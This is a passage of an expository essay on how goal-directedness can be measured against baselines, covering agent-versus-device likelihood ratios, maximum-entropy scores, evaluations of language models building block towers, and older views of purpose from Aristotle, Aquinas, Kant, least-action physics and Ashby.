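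Whether that omission matters depends on the observer's interests. An observer needs the physics to learn about fingers, but not to learn whether the order will go through. Dennett accepted that creatures with other senses or interests might notice different patterns from the ones we do, but he held that the patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them. He called his position mild realism. It lies between Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs must be structures in the brain and Richard Rorty's view that the pattern exists only for those who see it.

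Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism this amounts to, and proposes a stricter test. A physical system really has a pattern if a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. The thermostat would pass fairly well, because a single rule translates "heater on" into "too cold", but a reading of a robot that needed a separate rule for every twitch would do badly. Under this test, the answer depends somewhat more on the system and less on the observer, although the length of a program still depends somewhat on the language it is written in.

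Two readings of a system's goal can also predict its behaviour equally well. If a mouse has only ever met cheese, "it wants cheese" and "it wants food" may both fit what it does, though offering it bread might show which is right. Dennett expected that in some cases no test would separate the two readings. There would then be no fact about which goal the system really had, but it would still be a fact about the system, not the observer, that both readings predicted its behaviour well and most others did not.

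## Measuring goal-directedness against a baseline

We can say that a goal helps us predict what a torpedo does only if we know how well we could predict it without the goal. Several researchers have built this comparison into a definition of goal-directedness. They calculate how probable the observed behaviour would be for a system with a goal and for one without. To do this for a torpedo, they have to decide how one without a purpose would behave, though they don't need to find a real example.

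### Agents weighed against devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two large groups of hypotheses about a system, one made up of devices and the other of agents with goals. A device is a rule that gives the probability of every output after any history of inputs and outputs. An observer who doesn't know which device the system might be gives each one a weight, then takes the weighted average of the probability of the system's outputs under each device. This average is the device mixture, M<sub>d</sub>. The agent mixture, M<sub>g</sub>, is a similar average over goals. For each goal, the observer works out the best moves in every situation and assumes that an agent with that goal makes one of them except when it errs. The observer doesn't know how often the agent errs, so M<sub>g</sub> also averages over error rates.

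Before seeing any behaviour, the observer gives agents and devices a probability of one half each. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>d</sub> + M<sub>g</sub>)

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a simulated maze, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among four coloured balloons. A device responds only to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move. An agent knows the layout of the maze and has one of the balloons as its goal.

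For example, suppose the triangle makes ten moves, each the only best move towards the red balloon and a poor move towards the others. An agent whose goal is the red balloon would make ten best moves in a row with probability 1/11, averaged over all error rates. The four balloons have equal weights, so M<sub>g</sub> is about 1/44.

M<sub>d</sub> depends on the route. If the triangle moved in a straight line through open space, it met the same situation ten times and did the same thing each time, so M<sub>d</sub> is 1/286 and the path favours an agent by only 6.5 to 1. If the route twisted, so that the triangle met five different situations twice each and responded consistently in each, M<sub>d</sub> falls to 1/100,000 and the path favours an agent by about 2,300 to 1. The second ratio is larger because a device needs a separate rule for each situation, while a single goal explains every turn.

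The table gives results for five of the paths the researchers tested. The middle columns show −ln of each mixture, so a lower figure means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| Path | Devices | Agents | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in a circle | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by more than 250 million to 1 |
| Turning at every wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, by at least tens of millions to 1 |
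| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

(The published figures for the wall-following path do not quite agree with one another, but all of them strongly favour a device.)

The wasteful route to the blue balloon was better evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, and that this outweighed the wasted steps. This seems right, since a triangle that only reacts to walls would be unlikely to reach it.

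The wall-following result shows only that a simple turning rule describes the triangle better than a desire for a balloon does. Orseau and colleagues say the rule also describes it better than a desire to avoid walls, but the figures don't test this, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals in the agent mixture.

The random path shows a similar limit, because neither mixture describes it well. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 produces a figure of 138.63, which makes the path about 20 times as probable as it is under the device mixture and 240 times as probable as it is under the agent mixture. The formula does not include pure chance as a separate possibility, so it classified the triangle as probably a device.

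The result depends just as much on what counts as an agent. In another test, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. If agents had to keep the same goal throughout, the path favoured a device by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues used a mixture in which agents occasionally change goals, the same path favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to one.

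An agent in this sense does not need to plan ahead. The policy network of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, can play at a high level by reacting to each position without searching through later moves. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "turn on the heating when the room is colder than the setting" is about as simple as "keep the room near the setting".

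### If devices can do everything, or nothing

Orseau and colleagues also consider a device mixture that contains every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. A program of *n* bits gets a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. Researchers call this a universal prior.

Some of these programs work out the best action for a given goal and then take it. They are devices by definition, but they behave exactly like agents. We can turn a description of an agent into one of a device just by adding an interpreter, a program that takes a goal and computes what an agent with that goal would do. If the interpreter is *c* bits long, M<sub>d</sub> is at least 2<sup>−*c*</sup> times M<sub>g</sub>, so the evidence can never favour an agent by more than 2<sup>*c*</sup> to 1.

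With a device mixture this broad, the ratio in favour of agents has a limit set by the length of the interpreter, however long the observer watches the system pursue its goal. An interpreter of 20 bits, for example, would limit the ratio to about a million to one. A realistic interpreter would probably be much longer, so the limit may not matter much in practice.

A speed prior avoids this by also giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run, so a device that plans loses weight for the time it spends planning. But the agent mixture has no such penalty, because the observer works out the best moves for each goal without counting the computation against the agent. Orseau and colleagues point out that if every device also has a description as an agent, everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice, so that a goal of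 ten bits gets a weight of 2<sup>−20</sup> instead of 2<sup>−10</sup>. This may work, but we can't tell from the system's behaviour whether twice is the right amount.

Removing devices altogether has a more drastic effect. With M<sub>d</sub> gone, the formula becomes:

P(agent | behaviour) = M<sub>g</sub> / M<sub>g</sub> = 1

Without devices as an alternative, any behaviour to which the agent mixture gives a probability above zero would lead to the conclusion that the triangle is certainly an agent. The mixture gives every behaviour such a probability because agents sometimes err. Even the 100 random moves, to which it gave a probability of less than one in 10<sup>62</sup>, would lead to that conclusion. Someone who believes in universal purpose and gives devices a prior probability of zero would reach the same conclusion.

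### A mouse compared with a random mouse

MacDermott and colleagues wanted to measure the degree of goal-directedness rather than assign it a probability. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better a possible goal predicts a system's choices than the assumption that the system chooses at random.

A goal alone does not predict how often a mouse will make mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that a mouse could have. For each level, they take the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving that level on average, so that the model assumes nothing about the mouse except how successful it is. (Entropy measures randomness, hence the name.) With a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, these policies go towards the cheese with probability:

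e<sup>β</sup> / (e<sup>β</sup> + e<sup>−β</sup>)

β measures how strongly the goal influences the mouse's choice. When β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability that it moves toward the cheese approaches 1. If β is negative, the mouse tends to avoid the cheese.

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best-fitting β is ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives exactly 0.8. The baseline gives each direction a probability of 0.5. The score is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two predictions:

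0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

These scores are average log likelihood ratios, so they add up over repeated choices. If the first mouse gets the cheese eight times out of ten, its choices are about 7 times as likely if it is pursuing the cheese as if it is choosing at random. For the perfect mouse, ten successes are 1,024 times as likely. A longer task gives a system more opportunities to score, so a high total may reflect a long task as well as a strong goal.

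Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, because halving β then gives the same policy. Reversing the utilities does not change it either, so a mouse that avoids the cheese four times out of five also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently finding it, though they mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score.

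The score also can't distinguish a mouse that dislikes cheese from one that wants it but confuses left and right. As *Math for AI safety* notes, nobody can recover both a goal and beliefs about the world from behaviour without further assumptions.

When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score that any utility function in a chosen set achieves. For a mouse that either gets the cheese or doesn't, there are only three to consider: it prefers getting the cheese, prefers missing it, or is indifferent. They define the utility functions over outcomes, such as where the system ends up, and exclude its own actions, because otherwise the set would include a function that rewards the mouse for whatever it does. For the same reason, they say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

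They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them, and three times in ten the wind carries the agent one square further up than its move would have taken it. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff, and loses 1 anywhere else.

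The best policy for this task scored 37.8 nats. A policy with a 10% rate of random moves scored only 2.4, and one with a 50% rate scored 0.2. The drop to 2.4 is surprisingly steep for a policy that usually makes the right move. This is probably because, under the maximum-entropy model, a competent agent avoids serious mistakes more than minor ones, whereas an agent that sometimes moves at random is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a harmless detour. The agents in Orseau and colleagues' model err in that way, so their model would probably have suited this policy better.

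MacDermott and colleagues used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the same policy. The function they found scored 26.1 nats, more than ten times the score for the real task.

They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and four. The scores of the best policies for the stated goals were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The overall fall makes sense because more policies succeed at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming for the goal. When they used the neural network to choose the utility function, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The policies all headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal of just those squares predicted their behaviour better than the full stated goal.

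### Two ways to go left

The measure's baseline is a system that gives every available action the same probability. This baseline depends on how someone has listed the actions, so it is less neutral than it sounds.

Suppose the mouse can go left in two equivalent ways, by stepping off with its left paw or its right paw, which we count as separate actions. A random mouse now goes left with probability 2/3 and right with probability 1/3. Suppose also that a perfect mouse uses each paw half the time when the cheese is on the left. MacDermott and colleagues' best-fitting policy also splits evenly between equally good actions, so it predicts this mouse as well as possible.

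When the cheese is on the left, the model gives the mouse's action a probability of 1/2 and the baseline gives it 1/3, which contributes ln(3/2), or about 0.41 nats. When the cheese is on the right, the probabilities are 1 and 1/3, which contributes ln 3, or about 1.10. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, so the score is:

½ × ln(3/2) + ½ × ln 3 ≈ 0.75

The score has risen from 0.69 to 0.75, although the mouse still gets the cheese every time and a random mouse still gets it half the time. If we counted ten ways to go left, the score would be about 1.25.

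We could restore the original score by giving each *direction* a probability of one half, however many ways there are to go in it. Most people would do this with a mouse, because we know its choice of paw doesn't affect where it ends up. It would be harder to know which differences to ignore in an unfamiliar machine. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score may depend on how finely someone divides up decisions and outcomes. They recommend treating it as a measure of the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score may only mean that those were the wrong variables to measure.

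Other mice complicate the baseline further. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. A mouse that heads away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead its rival. To predict what a goal-directed mouse would do, an observer must work out what each mouse expects of the other. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows.

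### When chance is too easy to beat

Even a well-defined random baseline may be too weak. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) compare two ways of picking a policy. The first is to choose a reward function at random and find a policy that does best under it. The second is to choose a policy at random. They score a policy by how often the first method would produce it, divided by how often the second would.

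One experiment used a system with ten states and four actions in each, which allows 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, policies. A policy that resulted from one in 10,000 random reward functions would score about 105.

Counting such cases directly is rarely practical, so the researchers trained classifiers to guess which method had produced a policy. If a classifier gives the reward method a probability of 0.9, the policy scores 0.9/0.1, or 9. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, since policies chosen for a reward did so less often. This can only be a rough guide, because a robot whose goal is to be in the kitchen will stay there once it arrives.

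When Xu and Rivera used worlds with less structure, the best policies for random reward functions were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, which made it hard to tell the two methods apart. They also spoiled some policies that had learned to drive a simulated taxi, changing 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Their classifiers rated the spoiled policies about as goal-directed as the originals. They reported this as a failed test, and it is a good reason not to rely on the classifiers yet.

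They describe random choice as a very poor baseline for highly coherent policies. Almost any such policy looks nothing like a random one, so the classifier's answers would cluster near 0 or 1 and no longer separate one policy from another. They propose making the comparison in stages instead. Suppose a policy is 20 times as likely to come from a reward function that rewards only a few states as from one that rewards many, and 50 times as likely to come from the many-state reward function as from random choice. It is then 1,000 times as likely to come from the few-state reward function as from random choice.

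The comparison between few and many rewarded states does not involve a purposeless policy, even an imaginary one. The resident could compare two torpedoes in the same way, but this would show only which kind of goal better explains a torpedo's behaviour. To show that the torpedo had a goal, the resident would still need to compare its behaviour with blind choice.

### How small a target

An older measure is based on the result a system achieves rather than on its actions. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed ranking all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, then finding what share rank at least as high as the one it achieved. If the share is 1/1,024, the system has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power, because 1,024 is 2<sup>10</sup>.

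Calculating the share requires an assumption about how probable each outcome would be without the system. One option is to treat all outcomes as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, instead uses a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action.

Different baselines can give very different results. Suppose a bowl is divided into 1,024 equally sized places where a ball might be, and the ball "prefers" to be low. When it comes to rest in the lowest place, it has exerted 10 bits of optimisation compared with a ball put in a place at random, but none compared with what any ball does when nobody interferes.

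A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the number of bits is also not a likelihood ratio. Suppose we know that any optimiser at work would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence *against* an optimiser, even though an outcome that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 times.

Another commenter imagined an AI system whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads. The system can score no more than about one bit on this measure, even if it destroys the coin and then uses vast resources to check that the coin is gone. The score depends on how unlikely the success was, which in this case is a very poor guide to how hard the system tried.

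### Comparing a system with its own abilities

A system may also fail because it isn't capable of succeeding. A mouse that can't smell may want cheese as much as any other mouse but do no better than chance. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore use two reference points, random choice and what the system could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

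Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

A system that uses its abilities fully scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower by choosing two blocks from a set. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, but the measurements are inexact. With five blocks to choose from, two random ones have an average total height of 15 cm, and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. A model that could measure perfectly but built towers averaging 17 cm would gain 2 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.5 cm, for a score of 0.8. If a less accurate model could average only 17 cm at best, the same towers would give it a score of 1.

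Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing each ability separately. They first asked the model only to measure blocks and recorded its errors, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it made errors of the same size while building. Other tasks included arranging blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions, a fifth of the model's actions went wrong at random, and passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared as distractions.

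They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not use their abilities fully, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

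The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. But developers have since released much more capable models, so these results describe only the systems of early 2025.

The method assumes that models use their abilities more fully on short tasks than on long ones. A model that made equally little effort on both would appear to be fully goal-directed but have poor abilities. The score also measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, in which case a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity instead.

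Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that taking ability into account could, in theory, deal with the stone that "wants" cheese. The formula does not quite do this. A stone's best possible result is the same as its random result, so its score is 0/0, which is undefined. An undefined score is arguably better than zero, because the test could not have revealed whether the stone had the goal.

More recent work examines a model's internals as well as its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of various sizes and compared its moves with the best possible ones. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference.

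The researchers then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. That last figure should be compared with its own baseline, since many mistaken moves would bring the model closer to the key by accident.

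In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67% of the time. It might have favoured that route for other reasons, so the researchers also ran it in the same grids without the key. It reached the goal in 75.5% of attempts without the key and 71.4% with it. Comparing the model's behaviour with and without the key is more informative here than comparing it with a model that moves at random.

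Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that looks aimless on the full grid may therefore be sensible on the model's inaccurate map. If we compared the model's moves only with the best possible ones, we would count such a move as a lapse in goal-directedness.

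### Choosing what to compare with

The resident can use any of these measures in the workshop, but first has to choose a baseline.

Suppose that each second a torpedo can steer left, steer right or go straight. A ship lies directly ahead, and the torpedo goes straight for ten seconds and hits it. A torpedo that steered at random would go straight for all ten seconds in one run out of 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049. If a homing torpedo would be certain to do it, the run favours homing over random steering by 59,049 to 1. But a torpedo with its rudder jammed straight would also be certain to do it, so the run is no evidence of a goal when compared with that baseline.

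If the ship turns several times and the torpedo follows it, the jammed rudder is ruled out, and random steering is still very unlikely to produce the same path. A stronger rival explanation is that the torpedo follows the rule "steer towards the louder side". This rule predicts the path as well as the goal of reaching the ship does and is about as simple, so the torpedo becomes a borderline case, like the thermostat.

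The law of inertia gave Newton a single baseline for the moon, the path it would follow if nothing attracted it. No comparable law describes how a torpedo behaves without a goal, so an observer has to choose the baseline. The observer can partly compensate by trying several baselines and giving more weight to results that hold against all of them. Anyone who reports that the torpedo scored 11 nats must also state the baseline, since the same run scores 11 nats against random steering and zero against a jammed rudder.

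## Principles under which everything pursues an end

An observer who compares a homing torpedo with one whose rudder has jammed has to accept that a torpedo might have no goal. Some philosophers, however, have held that everything in nature must have an end, and some scientists have stated laws that seem to give one to every physical system. Most of them also drew a further distinction, such as between a person who chooses an end and a stone that merely has one. Evidence about a particular cat or torpedo usually bears on that distinction, not on the general principle that everything has an end.

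### Aristotle on winter rain and teeth

Aristotle began his best-known defence of ends in nature with the case against them. Vapour rises, cools and falls as rain. Corn grows as a result, but the rain does not fall to make it grow, any more than it falls to spoil a crop on the threshing floor. Perhaps front teeth likewise come up sharp and back teeth broad by necessity, and animals with useful teeth then survive while the others die out. Empedocles, an earlier philosopher, had supposed that a race of oxen with human faces died out in a similar way.

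Aristotle, in his *Physics*, gave a reply that has roughly these steps:

1. Things come about either by coincidence or for an end.
2. Teeth come up in the same way always, or nearly always.
3. The results of coincidence do not come about always, or nearly always.
4. So teeth come up for an end.

The third step contrasts regular events with chance ones. Aristotle pointed out that people do not attribute frequent rain in winter to chance, but would if it rained often in summer. His argument that nature acts for ends therefore relies on events that do not happen for an end.

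He gave good examples of such things. A man collecting money for a feast goes somewhere on other business and happens to meet someone who owes him a contribution. A tripod falls and lands on its feet, so it can be used as a seat. A horse wanders off and so escapes danger. Somebody could have aimed at each of these results, but nobody did. These examples would make a better contrast class for the resident of the workshop than a roulette wheel, because a single lucky landing looks just like a deliberate one.

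Suppose a falling tripod lands on its feet one time in twenty. Ten good landings in a row would have a probability of about one in ten trillion, so chance would be a very poor explanation. But the tripod might land upright because it has lead feet, and other causes without a purpose might also produce regular results. Aristotle's first step leaves out this possibility, and Weigel (2024), in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way*, raises the same problem for later versions of the argument. In the case of teeth, we now know that animals inherit the shape from parents whose teeth worked well enough for them to breed.

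Aristotle did not think that everything regular has an end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality*, he denied that eclipses of the Moon have a final cause, or end. On the entry's reading, his argument about teeth concerns the regular match between their shape and what the animal needs them for, rather than regularity alone. He offered ends as the best explanation of this match, without claiming to have proved that they exist. Scholars still disagree about whether he thought winter rain had an end. If eclipses have no end, his principle is not strictly universal, so attributing an end to teeth distinguishes them from some other things.

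Aristotle's emphasis on regularity makes the Moon a better example of purpose than a cat, whose path changes with the mouse it is chasing. Wattles (2006), in *Teleology Past and Present*, quotes a passage in which Aristotle finds order more plainly in the heavens than in animals, and so thinks it more plausible that the heavens came about by a purposive cause. Later criteria of persistence and plasticity make the cat the better example, because they require a system to reach a constant outcome by varying its movements.

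Aristotle also thought that nature could fail, producing a malformed animal much as a grammarian sometimes makes a mistake in writing or a doctor sometimes pours out the wrong dose. So even in a world that was purposeful throughout, an observer could compare successes with failures. This might help to show what end a process has, but only someone who already thought it had one would count the malformed animal as a failure.

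### Aquinas on everything that acts

In *Whether it is proper to the rational nature to act for an end?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas wrote that every agent necessarily acts for an end. He counted fire and stones as agents, since they produce effects. He argued that an agent which did not tend towards some particular effect would not do one thing rather than another. Fire heats things and does not cool them, so on this argument it must tend towards heating, which is its end.

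It is hard to think of anything this would exclude. *Of God and His Creatures*, a translation of another of his works, gives his answers to some apparent exceptions. Contemplation serves no further end because it is an end in itself. People play for its own sake, or to return to work refreshed. Someone who strokes his beard without noticing has no end in mind, but some impulse of the imagination or the body still directs the movement to an end. In a footnote to *That every Agent acts to some End*, a chapter of the same work, the translator asks about the path of a snowflake. Aquinas would probably have said that the snowflake was seeking water's proper place, below air and above earth, but the translator prefers the chapter's own answer, that every agent tends to some definite effect.

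If a thing's end is the definite effect it tends to have, then the snowflake's end is to land wherever such a snowflake would land. This is close to the utility function that rewards a robot for its own twitches. A machine that recovers from ten knocks and one that recovers from none of them both produce definite effects, so neither result could count against the principle.

Aquinas made a stronger claim in his Fifth Way, an argument for the existence of God: natural bodies usually act so as to obtain what is best. Weigel explains that "best" here means best for the kind of thing in question, not perfect. One of Aquinas's examples was heat, which can break things down. This is useful only up to a certain point and in a certain way, and Aquinas thought that heat alone could not explain why it so often stops there. His claim rules out a world in which fires usually burn too hot for anything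 to benefit. But he also held that harm to one creature can serve the order of the whole, as when a lion lives by killing other animals, and this reasoning is compatible with a great deal of harm.

Aquinas also argued from the way we find fault. We blame a physician, but not a builder, for failing to heal a patient, because only the physician aims to heal. We also find fault with monstrous births, so Aquinas concluded that nature must be aiming at something when animals reproduce. An observer can look for this kind of fault-finding as a sign of purpose, but it hardly supports a universal principle, because few people find fault with a stone that stops halfway down a hill.

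The clearest difference between people and stones in Aquinas's account is who directs their actions. An arrow reaches its target because an archer aims it, but human beings direct themselves because they know what an end is. Other animals may be aware of what they are after, but they do not know it as an end, and stones are not aware of anything, so Aquinas thought God directs both. Weigel adds that, for Aquinas, a natural agent tends to one kind of effect, so an oak never grows apples, whereas a rational agent can produce contrary effects, as when a person chooses between pizza and a salad for lunch.

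We can look for evidence of this difference by observing what a thing does on different occasions. The homing torpedo would presumably belong with the arrow, since its designers chose its target. Aquinas could therefore help the resident find out which machines set their own ends, but not whether they have ends. William of Ockham, a century later, thought that explanations in terms of ends suited only voluntary actions. His view restores the contrast class by giving up the principle that everything pursues an end.

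### Kant's guide for inquiry

Immanuel Kant distinguished two claims in his *Critique of Judgment* (1790). One is that some or all things in nature come from a cause that acts intentionally. The other is that we can understand how those things are possible only by thinking of such a cause. Kant held that we could never establish the first claim, and that the second was enough for science. In his view, we do not observe purposes in nature but "merely add this concept to nature's products in our thought".

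On this view, a principle that everything has a purpose is advice about how to investigate nature. Advice needs to be useful, but it does not need evidence that it is true, so it does not matter that there are no purposeless things to compare with purposeful ones. In the seventeenth century, the physician William Harvey reportedly told Robert Boyle that he thought of the circulation of the blood by asking why the veins have valves that let blood through in only one direction. Asking what a snowflake's six sides are for has not led to anything comparable. An observer can compare the two questions by what people discover when they ask them, even if neither valves nor snowflakes have purposes in themselves.

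Kant thought that the advice was useful for nature as a whole but indispensable only for organised things such as plants and animals. *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck* (Kreines, 2005) explains why. Saying that one thing is *for* another implies that the benefit to the second helps to explain why the first is there. When a sea retreats, it may leave sandy soil in which pine trees flourish. The retreat benefits the trees, but we can explain it without mentioning them, so we have no reason to say that the sea retreated for their sake. Similarly, various things make it possible for people to live in the Arctic, but Kant could not see why people had to live there.

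Kant therefore set two conditions for a natural purpose. The parts must be there because of what they do in the whole, and they must themselves produce the whole. The retreating sea meets neither condition. A watch meets only the first, because a watchmaker puts it together. A tree seems to meet both, since its leaves feed the trunk that grew them.

This would give the resident an excellent contrast class if anyone could tell which things meet the conditions. But on Kreines's reading, Kant denied that we can know even that a tree meets them. On this reading, we can know only that trees seem to us to meet the conditions and that it helps to study them as if they did. Kant was also too confident that no future Newton would explain a blade of grass by laws without intention, since natural selection explains much of what he thought such laws could not.

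In *Kant and Teleology*, Teufel (2025) reads Kant's universal principle differently, as a demand that we assume nature has an order we can understand. All our judgments about the world rely on this assumption, but we become conscious of it only when certain objects give us a sense that they came from a concept, as a hammer comes from somebody's idea of a hammer. Teufel stresses that this sense does not depend on where the object came from or on any feature we can observe in it. If so, the sense distinguishes some objects from others in our experience, but it is not evidence that they have a purpose.

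### The path of a thrown ball

Physics has a principle that appears to mention ends without mentioning God or the human mind. Someone throws a ball straight up and catches it two seconds later. We can imagine many other ways in which the ball could have left the hand and returned to it in the same two seconds, such as by rising higher and moving faster. For each of these paths we can calculate a quantity called the action. At every moment we take the ball's energy of motion and subtract its energy of height, and then we add up the results over the whole flight:

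S = ∫ (½mv² − mgx) dt

Here m is the ball's mass, v its speed, x its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a ball of 1 kg, with g rounded to 10 metres per second squared, the real path reaches 5 metres. The table compares it with paths that have the same shape but are stretched or flattened:

| Greatest height | Motion total | Height total | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m (stays in the hand) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
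| 2.5 m | 8.3 | 33.3 | −25 |
| 5 m | 33.3 | 66.7 | −33.3 |
| 7.5 m | 75 | 100 | −25 |
| 10 m | 133.3 | 133.3 | 0 |

The real path has the lowest action. Changing the path's shape does not lower the action either, since a ball that rose to 5 metres and fell back at the same steady speed would also have an action of −25. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *A special lecture*, described the ball as striking a balance. It lowers the action by getting high early, but if it goes too high it has to move too fast to return in time.

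The calculation sounds like planning because it uses the place and time at which the flight ends. *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015) comments that it is as if the final state determined the path that leads to it.

The French mathematician Pierre-Louis Moreau de Maupertuis, who introduced the principle of least action in 1744, thought it revealed a purpose. He defined action as mass times speed times distance, and believed that nature uses as little of it as possible. *The Principle of Least Action as Interpreted by Nature* (2012) quotes him calling the principle "so worthy of the supreme Being". By 1746 he was treating it as a proof that God exists, as Van den Abbeel (2017) explains in *The Tension Between the Mathematical and Metaphysical Strands of Maupertuis' Principle*.

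Maupertuis first applied his principle to light, which bends when it enters water. Pierre de Fermat had already explained the bend by saying that light takes the quickest path. Maupertuis saw no reason for light to minimise time rather than distance, and proposed that it minimises action instead. He also believed, wrongly, that light travels faster in water than in air. It travels at about three quarters of its speed in air, so under Fermat's principle it minimises the distance in air plus four thirds of the distance in water. If light were instead a third faster in water, as Maupertuis would have needed to get the right angle, the path of least action would minimise the same sum. Fermat could therefore explain the bend as saving time, and Maupertuis could explain the same bend as saving action. Neither had independent evidence for the quantity he chose, so both made the mistake of deciding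 what a designer wanted after seeing the result.

A system doesn't always follow the path of least action, either. Feynman pointed out that "least" is strictly the wrong word. The principle requires only that very small changes to the path make no difference to the action, to a first approximation, and this can be true of a path even when another has less action. For example, a bead sliding freely over a smooth globe, far from any gravity, can travel between two points a quarter of the way round from each other by the short way or the long way round the same circle. The long way takes nine times as much action in the same time, but the principle allows both.

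Feynman's lecture derives Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration, from the principle of least action. Under this law, a ball thrown straight up at 10 metres per second loses 10 metres per second of upward speed every second, so it stops after one second and returns after two. This calculation doesn't require specifying the end of the flight in advance. *Between Laws and Models*, by the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield, argues on this basis that such equations suggest a reading in terms of ordinary causes at least as good as the one in terms of ends. The two descriptions are equivalent for these systems, so they predict the same path, and the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

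The supposed end is also arbitrary. If someone catches the ball at the top, it has still taken the path of least action to that point. The same is true of every other point it passed through, so the return to the hand has no special place in the law. Perry made the same point about the states in which cooling or slowing processes end.

It is still somewhat puzzling how a system seems to "choose" among possible paths. Quantum mechanics gives a partial answer, which Feynman helped to develop. All the paths contribute to what a particle does, but most of their contributions cancel out, except near the path that satisfies the principle, so no process has to compare the paths and pick the best.

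A missile that follows an aircraft obeys the principle of least action, just as a stone does. The simple version of the principle does not cover friction, which is involved in much of what happens in a missile, but Feynman explained that friction appears only because we ignore the motions of individual particles, whose fundamental laws take the same form. The missile turns when the aircraft turns, whereas a stone keeps to its path if somebody moves the hand that was going to catch it. We have to compare how each behaves when its target moves to see this difference, because all physical objects obey the principle.

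### Ashby and settling down

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, found something like purpose in any determinate system, meaning one in which each state leads to only one next state. He argued in *Principles of the Self-Organizing System* (1962) that such systems go to equilibrium, and that in doing so they select, because they leave some states and stay in others. He concluded that any isolated determinate system with unchanging laws will eventually contain "organisms" adapted to their "environments".

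His example was a computer whose memory holds random digits from 0 to 9. The computer repeatedly multiplies two of the digits and replaces the first with the last digit of the product. Two odd digits give an odd result, but an even digit multiplied by any other gives an even one, so the even digits gradually replace the odd ones. Zero multiplied by anything is zero, so the zeros then replace the rest. An observer could say that the zeros were well adapted, or that the memory had been trying to fill itself with them.

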